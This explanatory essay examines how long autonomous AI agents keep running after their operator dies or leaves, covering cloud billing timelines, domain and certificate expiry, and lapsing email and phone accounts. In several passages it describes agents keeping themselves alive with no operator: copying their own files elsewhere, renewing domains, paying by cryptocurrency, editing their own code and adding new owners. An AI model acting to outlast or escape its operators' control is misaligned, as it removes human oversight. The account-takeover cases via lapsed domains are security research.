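An operator can avoid the model company by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. There is no key or credit to expire, and the developer can't withdraw a copy already on the operator's disk.

An agent is easy to move because its own files are small. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay about agents that copy themselves, estimates that the files unique to an OpenClaw agent total about 50 kilobytes. The model the agent runs on is much larger. The essay estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about one terabyte, at two bytes per parameter.

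Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters would need 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 15 gigabytes at the same compression, which a high-end home graphics card can hold. Most individual operators would therefore have to accept a smaller, less capable model.

The essay argues that only the most sophisticated models at the time could work as long-running agents, and predicts that open models will catch up. The trial by Shapira and colleagues suggests that some open models were already close, since most of its agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. But Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a model small enough for a home computer would perform.

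Buying hardware to run a model locally can easily cost more than it saves. If a suitable computer costs $2,500 and draws 300 watts on average, it would use 216 kilowatt-hours a month, or about $32 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would pay for itself in about three years if it replaced a model bill of $100 a month. If the bill were $50, that would take almost twelve years, longer than the computer is likely to last. Renting a graphics processor at $2 an hour would cost about $1,460 a month and would again require the account and payment card that the operator was trying to avoid.

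A cheaper compromise is to buy access to an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. The agent still needs a key and credit, but another host may offer the model if the first one drops it. Some hosts accept cryptocurrency, which an agent may be able to pay without its operator's card.

Once the operator is gone, a home computer running an agent may not restart properly after a power cut, and it will stop when the electricity or internet company closes the account. A relative clearing the house may also unplug it without realising that an agent is running on it. An agent on a rented server with a year's prepaid credit would keep running in these cases.

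## Cloud accounts and the data in them

An agent on a rented server stops when the hosting company turns off the machine, and it loses its memory files and keys when the company erases the disk. After an unpaid bill, the gap between shutdown and erasure can be less than a week or more than three months. Until the disk is erased, someone who pays the bill can usually bring the agent back with its memory intact. Afterward, reviving it requires a copy of its files from somewhere else.

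### From a failed charge to an erased disk

Most hosting companies follow a similar sequence when a charge fails. They first try any other card on the account and email the account holder. The agent may keep running for a while. DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* describes a "past due" stage in which customers can't create new servers but existing ones stay on. If nobody pays, the hosting company suspends the account, powers down its machines, and later deletes the data on them.

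At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the first of these dates is the hardest to predict. The June 2026 customer agreement lets AWS suspend a customer who owes money as soon as it gives notice. The customer then has 30 days to pay before AWS closes the account.

AWS is inconsistent about how long a closed account can be reopened. Its guide to closing an account, its page on reopening one, and an announcement by AWS (2025) all give 90 days from closure. But its page on suspended accounts, updated in March 2026, says that closure becomes permanent after 60 days. Perhaps the longer period applies only when customers close their own accounts, since an older page, *My account is suspended, and I want to regain access*, mentions the 90 days in connection with customers who did so. For anyone planning to recover an account, 60 days is the safer assumption.

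An unpaid account has an earlier deadline, because AWS requires full payment of the balance within 30 days of closure, whichever reopening period applies.

Google Cloud publishes fewer dates. According to Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*, a declined payment can get the billing account suspended, which stops every service in every project linked to it. That includes access to Gemini models, even if the customer has prepaid credit left, so an agent can lose its model because of an unpaid server bill. If the account stays invalid for a "protracted period", Google may permanently remove the machines.

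Cheap hosts can move much faster. Time4VPS's *How do you handle delayed payments?* sets out a sequence that takes only a week.

| Stage | AWS | Google Cloud | Time4VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fails or falls due | Day 0; AWS may charge another payment method on the account | Day 0; Google charges a backup card if there is one | Day 0; the invoice goes out 15 days earlier |
| Suspension | No fixed day | No fixed day | Day 1 |
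| Closure or termination | 30 days after suspension | No fixed day | Day 3 |
| Last safe day to pay | 30 days after closure | Unknown; before Google removes anything | Before termination on day 3 |
| Data erased | 60 or 90 days after closure | No fixed day | Day 7 |

Other hosts fall between these extremes. The South African host xneelo deactivates its cloud servers on day 10 and deletes them on day 28. Liquid Web also deletes all server data after 28 days. The German host Hetzner normally gives customers ten days to pay, then sends reminders, and then decides case by case whether to lock servers, cancel them or delete the account. Its *Payment Overview* (2025) does not guarantee that any data will survive.

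Hosts also change their published deletion periods, so an old figure is a poor basis for an estimate. An earlier version of the DigitalOcean page said that deletion would follow 14 days of suspension. The version edited in May 2026 says that the speed of deletion depends on the account and that the company publishes no fixed timelines.

### The time left to revive the agent

Suppose the translation company's server is on AWS and the founder's card also pays for it. The card expires in March 2028, nobody updates the card details, and the charge on 3 April fails. If AWS suspends the account on 20 April, it will close the account on 20 May. The company then has until 19 June to pay. AWS will erase the agent's memory and keys on 19 July at the earliest, or on 18 August if the 90-day rule applies.

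If the same bill had been due at Time4VPS on 3 April, the server would have gone offline on 4 April and the data would have been unrecoverable by 10 April. A director who noticed at the end of April that customers were getting no replies could still save the first agent, but not the one at Time4VPS.

The safest assumption is that an agent on AWS stops the day AWS suspends the account, though the evidence is not quite conclusive. In the forum thread *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, David C. writes that AWS does not immediately terminate running machines, but that customers can't reach them and calls to AWS services fail. AWS uses "terminate" to mean deleting a machine, so a program on it might keep running for a time.

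Nobody can copy the memory files out of a suspended AWS account without first paying the bill. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, may be less strict. An older edition of Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* says that a disabled subscription's machines stop and its storage becomes read-only, a state that lasts between 1 and 90 days. During that time, someone with the right login might be able to copy the files without restarting the agent.

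Stopping some machines also destroys the data on them. Google Cloud warns that it can't restart virtual machines that use local solid-state disks, which are physically attached to the host computer. An agent that keeps its memory on such a disk could lose it at the first suspension, even if somebody pays the next day.

Paying the bill doesn't always restart the agent. AWS says services come back automatically within minutes of a card payment, though it can take up to 24 hours. One customer reported in *AWS account still suspended 5 days after payment* that their production systems were still offline. Google and DigitalOcean customers may have to restart their machines by hand. The agent's program must also be set to start with the machine, or the server will run without it.

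Retention periods don't guarantee heirs time to recover the data either. AWS agrees not to delete a customer's content for 30 days after termination, unless it terminated the customer for failing to pay. In *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, a Google customer describes paying an overdue bill and finding five years of machines and network settings gone. The customer had missed the notice because it did not reach their personal account.

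Copying the files elsewhere is the best protection, and an agent can do this itself while it is running. Its own files are small enough to copy every night. The copy should be stored with a different company and billed to a different payment card. A storage provider may keep it longer than a server host would. Under its *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*, Wasabi blocks uploads from day 31 after a missed payment, ends access on day 61 and schedules deletion for day 90. Any copy of the keys should be encrypted.

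### Notices that need an answer

Unanswered notices can get a cloud account flagged even when its bills are paid.

Abuse reports are a particular risk for agents that send email or visit many websites. AWS may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that their use endangers its systems or anyone else's. Google Cloud may suspend a project if the owner doesn't fix a violation at once, according to its suspension guidelines. It emails the notice and appeal instructions to the owner.

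A project suspended for a violation may last longer than one with an unpaid bill. Google marks the suspended project for deletion after nine months and deletes it about 30 days later, but deletes some stored data much sooner. Somebody who discovers the suspension within the nine months can still appeal.

A thief with a stolen cloud key can also get the account suspended by starting expensive machines that look suspicious to the provider. Google warns that charges can continue for a short time after the suspension while machines shut down. It advises customers to replace their keys, delete anything they don't recognise and contact support. An agent with enough access could do the first two if it noticed in time, but the account holder would still have to dispute the bill.

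Providers may also want to know who they are dealing with. Google may ask for documents or a verification code before it lifts the suspension of a billing account. When AWS has suspended an account that owes nothing, it may email a request for more information.

AWS can also suspend the account of a company in liquidation, because its agreement permits suspension when a customer stops trading normally or enters insolvency proceedings, even if the bills are paid. AWS may not learn of the liquidation for some time if the company's card continues to work.

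Software changes arrive more slowly. AWS generally gives at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important feature that a customer uses, except in emergencies or for legal reasons. Even a small change could break a script that an agent uses to check on its own account. In September 2025, for example, AWS gave customers a year to stop using an old field that reports whether an account is active or suspended. An agent that can edit its own code could repair the script if it had read the notice or detected the error.

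Deleting the operator's login is another way to lose a project. If a relative closes the founder's Google account and she was the project's only owner, the project is left without an owner, or "orphaned". Google immediately marks some orphaned projects for deletion, but not those with recent activity or a linked billing account. A working agent's project would therefore probably survive, but nobody could manage it. Adding a second owner beforehand keeps the project from being orphaned.

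### Free plans, trials and credit grants

An agent that began as an experiment may be running on free credit, in which case its end date doesn't depend on a payment card. New AWS customers get up to $200 in credit and, in most cases, don't need to give a payment method. The free plan ends after six months or when the credit runs out, whichever comes first. With the full $200, an agent using $25 of server time a month would have enough credit for eight months but still stop after six.

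AWS suspends the account when the free plan ends and keeps the data for 90 days. Upgrading to a paid plan within those 90 days restores everything. InfoQ (2025) reports that AWS sends warnings when 50, 25 and 10 per cent of the credit is left, and again 15, 7 and 2 days before the plan ends. An agent can also look up its remaining credit and days through an API, but it can't use the API to upgrade if it has no login to the account's settings page.

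Google's trial is shorter, with $300 of credit for 90 days. Google then stops the machines and permanently deletes them after another 30 days unless someone upgrades the account. It warns that some data may be lost even within those 30 days. The credit can't pay for Gemini through AI Studio, Google's developer service, so an agent using both would lose its server and its model on different dates.

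Google also has a free tier with no end date. It includes one very small virtual machine in certain American regions and 30 gigabytes of disk, which is more disk than each agent had in the trial by Shapira and colleagues. A light agent that uses a model hosted elsewhere might run there without ever incurring server charges. But the billing account must stay in good standing, and Google says an invalid payment method can be enough to suspend it. Google can also change the free tier with 30 days' notice.

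Cloud credits granted to start-ups and researchers can hide an expired payment card. The provider does not charge the card while the credits last, so nobody learns that it has expired until the first charge fails.

Customers on AWS's paid plan can set a monthly spending limit of $20 or more for a project. AWS pauses a project that reaches its limit until the following month, so an agent that slightly exceeds its budget could go offline near the end of every month even if its account never lapses.

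### What only the owner's login can do

Every AWS account has a root user, the login tied to the account's email address. Ordinary users and roles, which are sets of permissions for people or software, can do only what someone has allowed. An agent should normally run under a limited role that lets it read its files and perhaps restart its machine.

Such a role can't close a standalone AWS account or ask for a closed one to be reopened. Both require the root user, and an account can be closed only through the website. Paying a bill requires access to the billing pages, which an operator might give an agent but usually has no reason to. An agent also can't make itself the customer, because AWS's agreement forbids transferring the account without written consent.

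An agent also has to act before its server stops. Once AWS suspends the account, the agent can't add a new card, even if it has permission, because it is no longer running. An agent on another host could add the card if it had its own access to the account.

AWS describes a customer who can't recover a closed account because the root user's email address uses a domain registered in that account. Closing the account suspends the domain, which stops the email the customer needs to recover the account, and they can't restore the domain without the account. Cloudflare recommends using an address at a well-known email provider and sharing it with a business partner, since many companies will help only someone who can use the registered address.

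Google divides these powers differently. A project's Owner controls what runs in it, while a Billing Account Administrator controls the account that pays for it. At the translation company, the person in charge of billing could stop the agent by disabling payment, even without access to its files.

Google also lets a service account be an Owner of a project. Anyone allowed to act as that account can then give other people access, and Google suggests this as a way for customers who have lost their logins to get back in. An agent with the same permission could add a new human owner after the first one disappeared. But a stranger could also persuade the agent to hand over the project, which is a good reason to withhold the permission.

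Unusually, Hetzner lets third parties add credit to a customer's account without logging in, by sending a bank transfer that quotes the customer or invoice number. A friend, or an agent with its own bank account, could keep a server running this way. Hetzner doesn't accept cryptocurrency, so a cryptocurrency wallet would not be enough. If Hetzner has already locked the server, someone must also ask its staff to unlock it.

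### Hosting at home or in an office

A computer at the operator's home has no hosting account to suspend. *Downtime and End of Life*, a design document for an assistant that runs on its operator's own machine, treats a person who still wants to run the assistant as a requirement, along with power, hardware and a network.

A household usually keeps paying for electricity and broadband for as long as it exists. If the operator's partner still lives there, the agent may run unnoticed for years on a computer beside the router. In an empty home, broadband will probably fail before electricity, because suppliers can cut it off with fewer formalities. The agent then loses access to its model unless the model runs on the same computer.

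Many home computers stay off after a power cut unless someone has changed a setting. If the disk is encrypted, the machine may also wait for a password at start-up that only the operator knew. A small battery helps with short outages, and testing a full restart once would reveal most of these problems.

A cloud provider replaces broken hardware as part of the service, but when an agent runs on a computer at home, a disk failure can end the agent and destroy its memory the same day, with no grace period. An agent with network access can watch for disk errors and copy its files elsewhere, but it can't replace the disk.

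If the agent stopped only because its computer lost power or its internet connection, the files on that computer can outlast those in any cloud account. No company will erase them, so a relative could plug in the computer three years later and find the agent's memory intact, though many of its keys would no longer work. Files on an office computer are less safe, because a liquidator may sell the computer or a landlord may clear the room. If nobody wipes the disk before a sale, the buyer also gets the agent's keys.

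An operator can also set up the agent to stop while the electricity and broadband still work. *Downtime and End of Life* describes an assistant that pauses its work when it loses contact with its operator. After a set period it shuts down and cancels its credentials where it can, and only a person can restart it.

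## Domain names, DNS and certificates

An agent can become unreachable if its domain name lapses, even if its server, model and files survive. An agent that works only through Discord and a ProtonMail mailbox doesn't need its own domain, but the translation company's agent does, because customers write to an address at the company's domain. Staff also use addresses at that domain to log in to the company's other accounts, so whoever buys the name after a lapse could get into some of them.

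A domain's registrant, the person or company named as its holder, pays a registrar for a term of one to ten years rather than buying the name outright. The registrar records the name with the registry, which manages all the names under an ending such as .com. Other computers use the domain name system (DNS) to find the servers that handle the domain's website and mail. A separate company often hosts the domain's DNS records. If that company closes the registrant's account, the domain stops working even if the registration has years to run.

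### From expiry to release

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, sets minimum rules for endings such as .com and .org. Its *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires a registrar to remind the registrant about a month before expiry and about a week before. If nobody renews, the registrar must send a third notice within five days after expiry.

Most registrars also offer automatic renewal from a stored card. Epik's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* (2023) describes a first attempt seven days before expiry and daily retries if the payment fails. Because the charge comes at most once a year, a domain can outlast the card by many months. If the operator paid for ten years in advance, a declined card won't affect the domain until the end of that term.

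After a domain name expires, the registrant can usually still renew it at the normal price during a grace period. ICANN does not guarantee this period and lets registrars delete an expired name at any time. The often-cited figure of 45 days comes from an arrangement between registries and registrars. On the expiry date, the registry typically extends the name by a year and charges the registrar, which gets its money back if it deletes the name within 45 days. The contract text in Nameshield's *Expired domain deletion policy* normally requires registrars to cancel unrenewed names by the end of that period.

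Deletion starts a 30-day redemption period, during which the name doesn't work but the old registrant can ask the same registrar to restore it. This typically costs $150 to $200 or more, according to DomainDetails. The name is then pending deletion for five days, and nobody can recover it. After that, the registry releases it to whoever registers it first.

Suppose the founder's card, which expires in March 2028, also pays for the company's .com domain, and the domain expires on 10 May 2028. DnsExit's *Deletion and Auto-Renewal Policies* allows normal renewal until day 30 and predicts deletion between days 31 and 35. If the registrar deletes the name on day 31, the dates are:

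| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 April | First reminder | Renew at the normal price |
| About 3 May | Second reminder; automatic renewal fails | Renew at the normal price |
| 10 May | Registration expires | Renew at the normal price |
| By 15 May | Third notice | Renew at the normal price |
| By 2 June | Registrar must switch off the name's DNS | Renew at the normal price |
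| 10 June | Registrar deletes the name; redemption begins | Pay to restore it |
| 10 July | Pending deletion begins | Nothing |
| 15 July | Registry releases the name | Try to register it before anyone else |

The agent could lose its mail well before June. ICANN requires registrars to switch off a domain's DNS for at least the last eight days in which the registrant can renew, but many do it sooner. DNSimple's *Domain Expiration Reference* lists a domain as inactive from its expiry date.

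A registrar that deleted the name on the day it expired would free it by 14 June, while one that waited the full 45 days would free it on 29 July. Registrars can also auction expired names, and Compudata's *Domain Expiration* warns that this may happen during the redemption period, so the company may not get a chance to buy the name back in July.

Country-code endings such as .uk, .us and .io follow their own registries' rules. DNSimple warns that some have no grace or redemption period, and that the registry may delete the name as soon as it expires. Others are close to the ICANN pattern. Under Melbourne IT's *Deletion and auto-renewal policy*, a .us name stops working on its expiry date, but the registrant has 40 days to renew it and another 30 to redeem it. The .ai ending, popular with AI projects, is Anguilla's country code, so assessing an agent with a .ai address requires checking the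 rules for that ending.

Some country and regional domains also restrict who can hold a name. Registrants of .eu names must have a qualifying link to the European Union or certain neighbouring countries, and many British holders lost their names after Brexit. A dissolved company could also lose its eligibility, even if it had paid years ahead.

### Suspension after an unanswered contact check

A registrar can switch off a paid domain within weeks if the registrant doesn't confirm their contact details. ICANN's standard contract with registrars gives the registrant 15 calendar days to respond. If they don't, the registrar must either verify the details by hand or suspend the domain until it has done so. The registration continues during the suspension.

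Registrars carry out this check after a new registration, a transfer to another registrar or a change to the registrant's details. They must also repeat it when they have reason to think the details are wrong, for example because an email bounced. Once a year, registrars email every registrant a reminder to review their details. The registrant doesn't have to answer, but if the reminder bounces because the mailbox has closed, the 15 days begin.

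A mailbox that closes through disuse can therefore bring down a domain that the operator paid for until 2035. The same can happen if a director replaces the dead founder's email address in the registrar's records but mistypes the new one, because the confirmation request won't reach the director.

Confirming an email address usually means clicking a link or returning a code, so an agent that can read the registrant's mailbox can do it. But if the domain is registered to a founder who has died, the agent can't make those details correct. If the registrar asks who holds the domain, someone with authority over the company or the estate has to answer.

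### When the registrar's notices go to the expiring domain

Many registrants give their registrar an email address on the domain they are registering. The two reminders before expiry arrive normally, but once the registrar switches off the DNS, mail to that address fails, including the third notice and any password reset for the registrar's website. Like the AWS customer with the closed account, the company then can't receive the email it needs to recover the domain until the domain is working again.

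A suspension after a contact check creates the same problem, because the registrar's next request for confirmation goes to a mailbox that the suspension has disabled. In either case, someone who still has the registrar password may be able to log in and fix the problem. Otherwise the company has to persuade the registrar's staff that it is the registrant.

ICANN recommends that registrars ask for a second email address outside the domain, and that they use another contact for the third notice if email to the first address has stopped working. A registrar can comply with the policy without doing either. An outside address helps only if someone reads the mail sent there, and at the translation company that reader could be the agent.

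An agent should act on the first two reminders. If it has access to the registrar's website and permission to spend, it can renew the name for several years at once while the card still works. It can also keep the expiry date in its memory files and check it against the public registration record. Compudata explains that for a few weeks after expiry, this record may already include the registry's automatic extra year. An agent that looked only at the new date would conclude that somebody had renewed the domain when it was still in its grace period.

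### What the next owner of the name receives

Whoever registers a released domain name can set up a mail server for it and receive any email sent to its old addresses. At the translation company, that would include customers' documents and password reset links for any account that uses a company address.

Matthew Bryant, a security researcher, tested this in January 2022 and described it in The Hacker Blog's *"Zero-Days" Without Incident*. He bought a lapsed domain that a programmer had used for his account at npm, the main registry for shared JavaScript code. His first password reset failed with an error, so he sent npm's support staff a deliberately plain request, and after three days they turned resets back on. The next reset email came to him, and he gained full control of a package installed about five million times a week. He published nothing and returned the account and domain to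 the programmer.

Bryant warned that accounts at GitHub, Slack and other services were vulnerable to the same attack if a password reset email was enough to get in. Requiring a second factor, such as a code from the operator's phone, can stop the attack.

If an agent is still running and takes instructions by email from the founder's address, the new owner of the domain can also recreate that address and use it to send the agent instructions. The usual checks for forged senders would not stop this, because they rely on DNS records that the new owner controls.

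A stranger can sometimes take over part of a domain that hasn't lapsed. After a hosting company deletes an unpaid server, it may give the server's IP address to another customer while the domain's DNS records still point there. Visitors to the domain would then reach that customer's machine. An agent can prevent this by removing the record before the hosting company deletes the server, if it can edit the DNS.

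### Lapsed domains at npm

The best count of accounts exposed to this kind of takeover is now five years old. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.63 million npm packages as they stood on 7 June 2021 and extracted about 93,000 email domains used by maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. A bulk search at the registrar GoDaddy listed 5,346 of the domains as available. In a random sample of 50, 33 were listed wrongly, so the researchers checked all 5,346 by hand and confirmed that 2,818 were available.

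The maintainers with those domains controlled 8,494 packages. The researchers did not try to take over any accounts, and those with two-factor authentication may have been safe. They also suspected that their bulk search had missed some lapsed domains, so the true number could be higher.

npm had already begun to tighten its logins. Bitdefender noted at the time that it had turned on two-factor authentication by default for its top 100 projects. In March 2022, as described in GitHub's *All npm accounts are now enrolled in login verification* (2022), npm began emailing a one-time code to anyone logging in without two-factor authentication. This protects against stolen passwords but does nothing against someone who has bought the maintainer's domain, because the code goes to them as well.

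An attack in May 2026 suggests that the weakness remained. Someone published three malicious versions of the popular package node-ipc from the account of a maintainer who had published nothing for four years. In *node-ipc Compromised*, Carta (2026) argues that the attacker probably bought the maintainer's lapsed domain and reset the password. Carta did not see the reset and sells a service that looks for such domains, but the timing fits. Carta dates the new registration to 10 March, while a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) dates it to 7 May, a week before the attack. The domain had expired in January 2025, more than a year before either date. The malicious code collected cloud keys, the settings of AI coding tools and other secrets, so an agent that installed it could have had its own credentials stolen.

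npm has since added delays. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) describes a 72-hour freeze on publishing when the account behind a widely used package changes its email address or uses a recovery code. In September 2026, according to GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026), the hold after a recovery-code login became universal. A buyer who already controls the registered address has no need to change it, and neither announcement mentions ordinary password resets.

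PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, checks for expiring domains and stops treating email addresses on them as verified, which blocks password resets, according to its *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). It did this to more than 1,800 addresses in the first few months of these checks.

npm's latest plans also affect agents that publish software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that access tokens which bypass two-factor authentication will lose the right to publish directly. An agent with such a token could prepare a new version, but a person would have to approve it, which nobody can do once the operator has gone.

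### Certificates

A TLS certificate lets a browser or program confirm that it has reached the right server for a domain and then encrypt the connection. When the certificate expires, browsers show a warning and many programs refuse to connect. The agent can still make outgoing calls to its model, but customers may be unable to use its website and other services may stop sending it data.

Certificates expire more often than domains, and their maximum lifetime is falling. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, approved the reductions in 2025. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* sets the maximum lifetimes below. An issuer can also reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, for the periods given in GlobalSign's *Upcoming Changes to TLS Validity FAQs* and the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025).

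| Certificate issued | Maximum life | Maximum reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

One reason for the change is that a certificate can remain valid after its domain has changed hands. At present, an issuer can rely on a 200-day-old domain check to issue a certificate that lasts another 200 days, so the former registrant might still hold a valid certificate 400 days after the check. From March 2029, that period falls to 57 days.

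Shorter lives make little difference to a server that renews its own certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, provides them free through an automated process:

1. A program on the server regularly checks the certificate and asks for a new one when about a third of its life remains.
2. The issuer replies with a random code and asks the program to publish it at a particular web address on the domain or in its DNS records.
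3. The program publishes the code, and the issuer looks it up from several places on the internet to confirm that the applicant controls the domain.
4. The program sends the issuer a new public key and keeps the matching private key on the server.
5. The issuer signs a certificate for that key, and the program installs it and reloads the web server.

The process needs no payment card, passport or human approval, so an agent that controls its server can keep its certificate valid for as long as the domain works and an issuer offers the service. Even if the certificate expired months ago, the agent can usually get a new one within minutes. The new certificate does the same job, and there is no redemption fee.

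Automatic renewal can still fail if its schedule is out of date. Let's Encrypt certificates last 90 days, but their lifetime will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and 45 days on 16 February 2028. DNSimple's *SSL Certificate Validity Changes (2026 - 2029)* gives the same dates. A script that renews every 60 days now does so 30 days before expiry. That margin will shrink to four days in February 2027, and from February 2028 each certificate will expire 15 days before the script renews it. An agent can correct the schedule itself, but only if it notices the problem, and Let's Encrypt stopped emailing expiry warnings in 2025.

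Certificates that somebody installs by hand are poorly suited to an agent without an operator. One bought today lasts at most 200 days. If the operator died before replacing it, the agent could replace it with a free one, as long as the agent controlled the web server or the DNS.

Some paid certificates also name the company, and the issuer checks that the company exists before it renews them. Once the translation company dissolves, the agent can't truthfully pass that check. It can switch to a certificate that names only the domain, which browsers accept just as readily.

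## Email addresses, phone numbers and social-media accounts

Account recovery usually relies on a link sent by email or a code sent by text message. Both normally go to the operator, and the operator's email address and phone number can lapse without anyone cancelling them. Email providers can close a mailbox that nobody has opened for a year or two. In the United States, carriers can reassign a phone number to someone else 45 days after disconnecting it. An agent that is already logged in may not notice either loss until it next has to verify its identity.

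### Mailboxes that close through disuse

Google may delete a personal account, including its Gmail messages, after two years without use. Reading or sending an email counts as use, as does watching a YouTube video or signing in to another company's website through Google. Google doesn't list receiving an email as use. The rule doesn't cover accounts that an employer set up, which depend on the employer continuing to pay.

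Google also treats an unused account as active if it has a current subscription or a gift card balance, or if it was used to buy a digital item such as a film. An operator who once bought a film may therefore have protected the mailbox for years without knowing it. For other accounts, Google promises in *Updating our inactive account policies* to send several notices over the months before deletion. These go to both the account and its recovery address, so an agent that reads either mailbox has time to act.

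Microsoft's user agreement requires people to sign in to an Outlook.com inbox at least once a year and to the Microsoft account itself at least once every two years (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft can't retrieve the data after it closes an account. Its summary of the agreement that took effect on 30 September 2026 lists no change to either limit (Microsoft, 2026).

Microsoft (2019) exempts accounts with an active subscription, an unspent balance or certain purchases from closure, but doesn't mention the separate one-year limit for the inbox. It is safer to assume the mailbox can close while the account stays open.

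Suppose the translation company's founder last signed in to her personal email on 1 March 2028. Microsoft could close the inbox from 1 March 2029 if she used Outlook.com, and Google could delete the account from 1 March 2030 if she used Gmail. Microsoft doesn't give old addresses to new users, so password resets sent to a closed Outlook.com mailbox fail instead of reaching someone else, as they could with a lapsed domain.

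It is less clear whether the agent's own use of a mailbox keeps it open. An agent that checks Gmail every half hour is reading email, but Google defines activity as something users do when signing in or while signed in. Its policy doesn't mention programs that read mail through an API. Microsoft requires a sign-in, and an agent with a working token may go years without signing in.

The cautious approach is to count only sign-ins through the provider's website as account activity and to record the date of the last one. An agent with the password could sign in twice a year. But a login from a rented server can look suspicious and trigger a verification request on the operator's phone, so the operator should test the agent's login while they can still respond to such requests.

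### Phone numbers that pass to strangers

A phone number usually lasts as long as somebody pays for it. If the operator's payment card fails, the carrier will eventually suspend the line and then disconnect it. Relatives may cancel the contract much sooner, because a phone bill is easy to recognise and they have no reason to think an agent needs the number.

American carriers must then wait at least 45 days before giving the number to someone else. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted this minimum in *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2019). *Reminder of 45-Day Minimum Aging Period for Numbers* (2022), from NANPA, the administrator of American phone numbers, also gives maximum waits of 90 days for residential numbers and 365 days for business numbers.

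If the founder has an American residential number and her family cancels it on 2 May 2028, a stranger could have it by 16 June. The carrier must end the waiting period by 31 July, but may take longer to find a new customer. It could hold back a business number until 2 May 2029.

The waiting period doesn't necessarily give the old customer a right to reclaim the number. Telnyx, which supplies numbers to businesses, gives customers 15 days to buy back a number they disconnected, according to its *What is the Reassigned Numbers Database*. After that, Telnyx treats the disconnection as permanent and reports it to a national database, which callers can check before ringing an old number. The database helps with login codes only if the company sending them checks it too.

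The phone number's next holder receives any texts and calls still meant for the operator, including login codes. The main evidence on how often this exposes accounts is Lee and Narayanan's *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* (2021). It sampled 259 numbers that Verizon and T-Mobile were offering to subscribers and found 171 tied to an existing account on at least one of six websites. Princeton University lists the six as Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Yahoo.

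An attacker could look through the available numbers on a carrier's website, check which ones had linked accounts and take one of those numbers. Password reset codes sent by text would then go to the attacker. For 100 of the 259 numbers, the researchers also found a linked email address that had appeared in a password breach. An attacker who obtained the breached password could log in without resetting it, even if the account also required a code sent by text.

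The researchers also obtained 200 recycled phone numbers for a week. According to Gizmodo Australia, 19 still received sensitive calls or messages, such as login codes and reminders to refill prescriptions.

The researchers deliberately selected numbers that were likely to have had a previous owner, so the 171 linked numbers don't show that two-thirds of all available numbers are exposed. They tested this selection with people-search websites, which returned results for 171 of the likely recycled numbers (the same figure by coincidence) but only 97 of 259 in a comparison group. A linked account also can't necessarily be taken over, because the website may require more than a texted code.

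The study is now five years old. Narayanan told Gizmodo that the two carriers had improved their documentation but had not made the attack harder. *Security policy audits* (2022) repeats the original counts without a new sample, so it's uncertain how many recycled numbers would give access to an existing account today. The scale of recycling is easier to establish, as Lee and Narayanan's *Phone number recycling creates serious security and privacy risks* cites an FCC figure of 35 million American numbers disconnected each year.

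Most people who get a recycled phone number will probably ignore a stranger's login codes, but the agent is still locked out because it never receives them.

### Locked out with the right password

An agent normally stays logged in by keeping a session cookie or an access token, which shows the provider that an earlier login succeeded. It may not need its password again for months. If the agent loses the cookie or token, or moves to another server, the provider sees a login from an unfamiliar machine and asks for a second factor, such as a texted code or a tap on the operator's phone. If the phone number no longer works, the agent can't log in even with the right password.

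An agent that copies its files to a new host because the old server's bill is unpaid can still lose access to its accounts. It will have its passwords, but logging in from a new location may trigger checks, such as a texted code, on several accounts at once. Its API keys will usually keep working because services don't normally require a texted code for API access.

A forced password reset causes a similar problem. A provider that suspects theft may reject the old password and send a reset link to the recovery channel. If Microsoft suspects that a third party is using an account fraudulently, it may suspend the account until the owner can reclaim it. An agent logging in from a data centre could raise that suspicion even if it has the operator's permission. Under its inactivity policy, Microsoft closes accounts that stay locked for more than two years.

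Microsoft lets some locked-out users back in after they complete a step headed "Let's prove you're human". It says that users who don't see this option have been locked out for suspicious activity or a breach of its terms, and must follow a link to ask for reinstatement.

Adding a new phone number may not work either. Google's *Verify your account* explains that Google limits how many times each number can be used to create or verify an account. Google suggests borrowing a relative's or friend's number, but this is less useful to an agent on its own. A recycled number may also still be linked to its previous owner's account on the service.

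An operator can avoid most of these lockouts by using an authenticator app instead of text messages. The app calculates each code from the time and a stored secret, so an agent with a copy of the secret can generate the codes without a phone. The operator can also give the agent one-time backup codes. But a thief who copies the server then gets both the password and the second factor. A passkey stored only on the operator's phone avoids that risk, but the agent can't use it once the phone is gone.

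### Rules for automated accounts on X

An agent that posts on a social network also depends on the network's rules for automation. X permits automated accounts but expects a person to be responsible for each one. X's *Automation rules* (2026) allow programs to post through its API, subject to limits on spam and unsolicited contact. An AI bot that writes its own replies needs X's written approval first. An agent that operates the website through a browser risks permanent suspension.

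X also requires an automated account to display an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to a human-managed account. The two accounts must remain connected, according to X's *About automated account labels*. Commercial use of the API requires a paid plan, which adds another charge to the operator's card.

The agent's account therefore also depends on the account it is linked to. If the translation company's agent posts on X and its account is linked to the founder's personal one, her family could have her account removed, which would break the link. The agent would then no longer meet the rule, even if its own key and plan were in order. Linking the agent's account to that of a colleague who is still around would solve the problem, but someone has to make the change.

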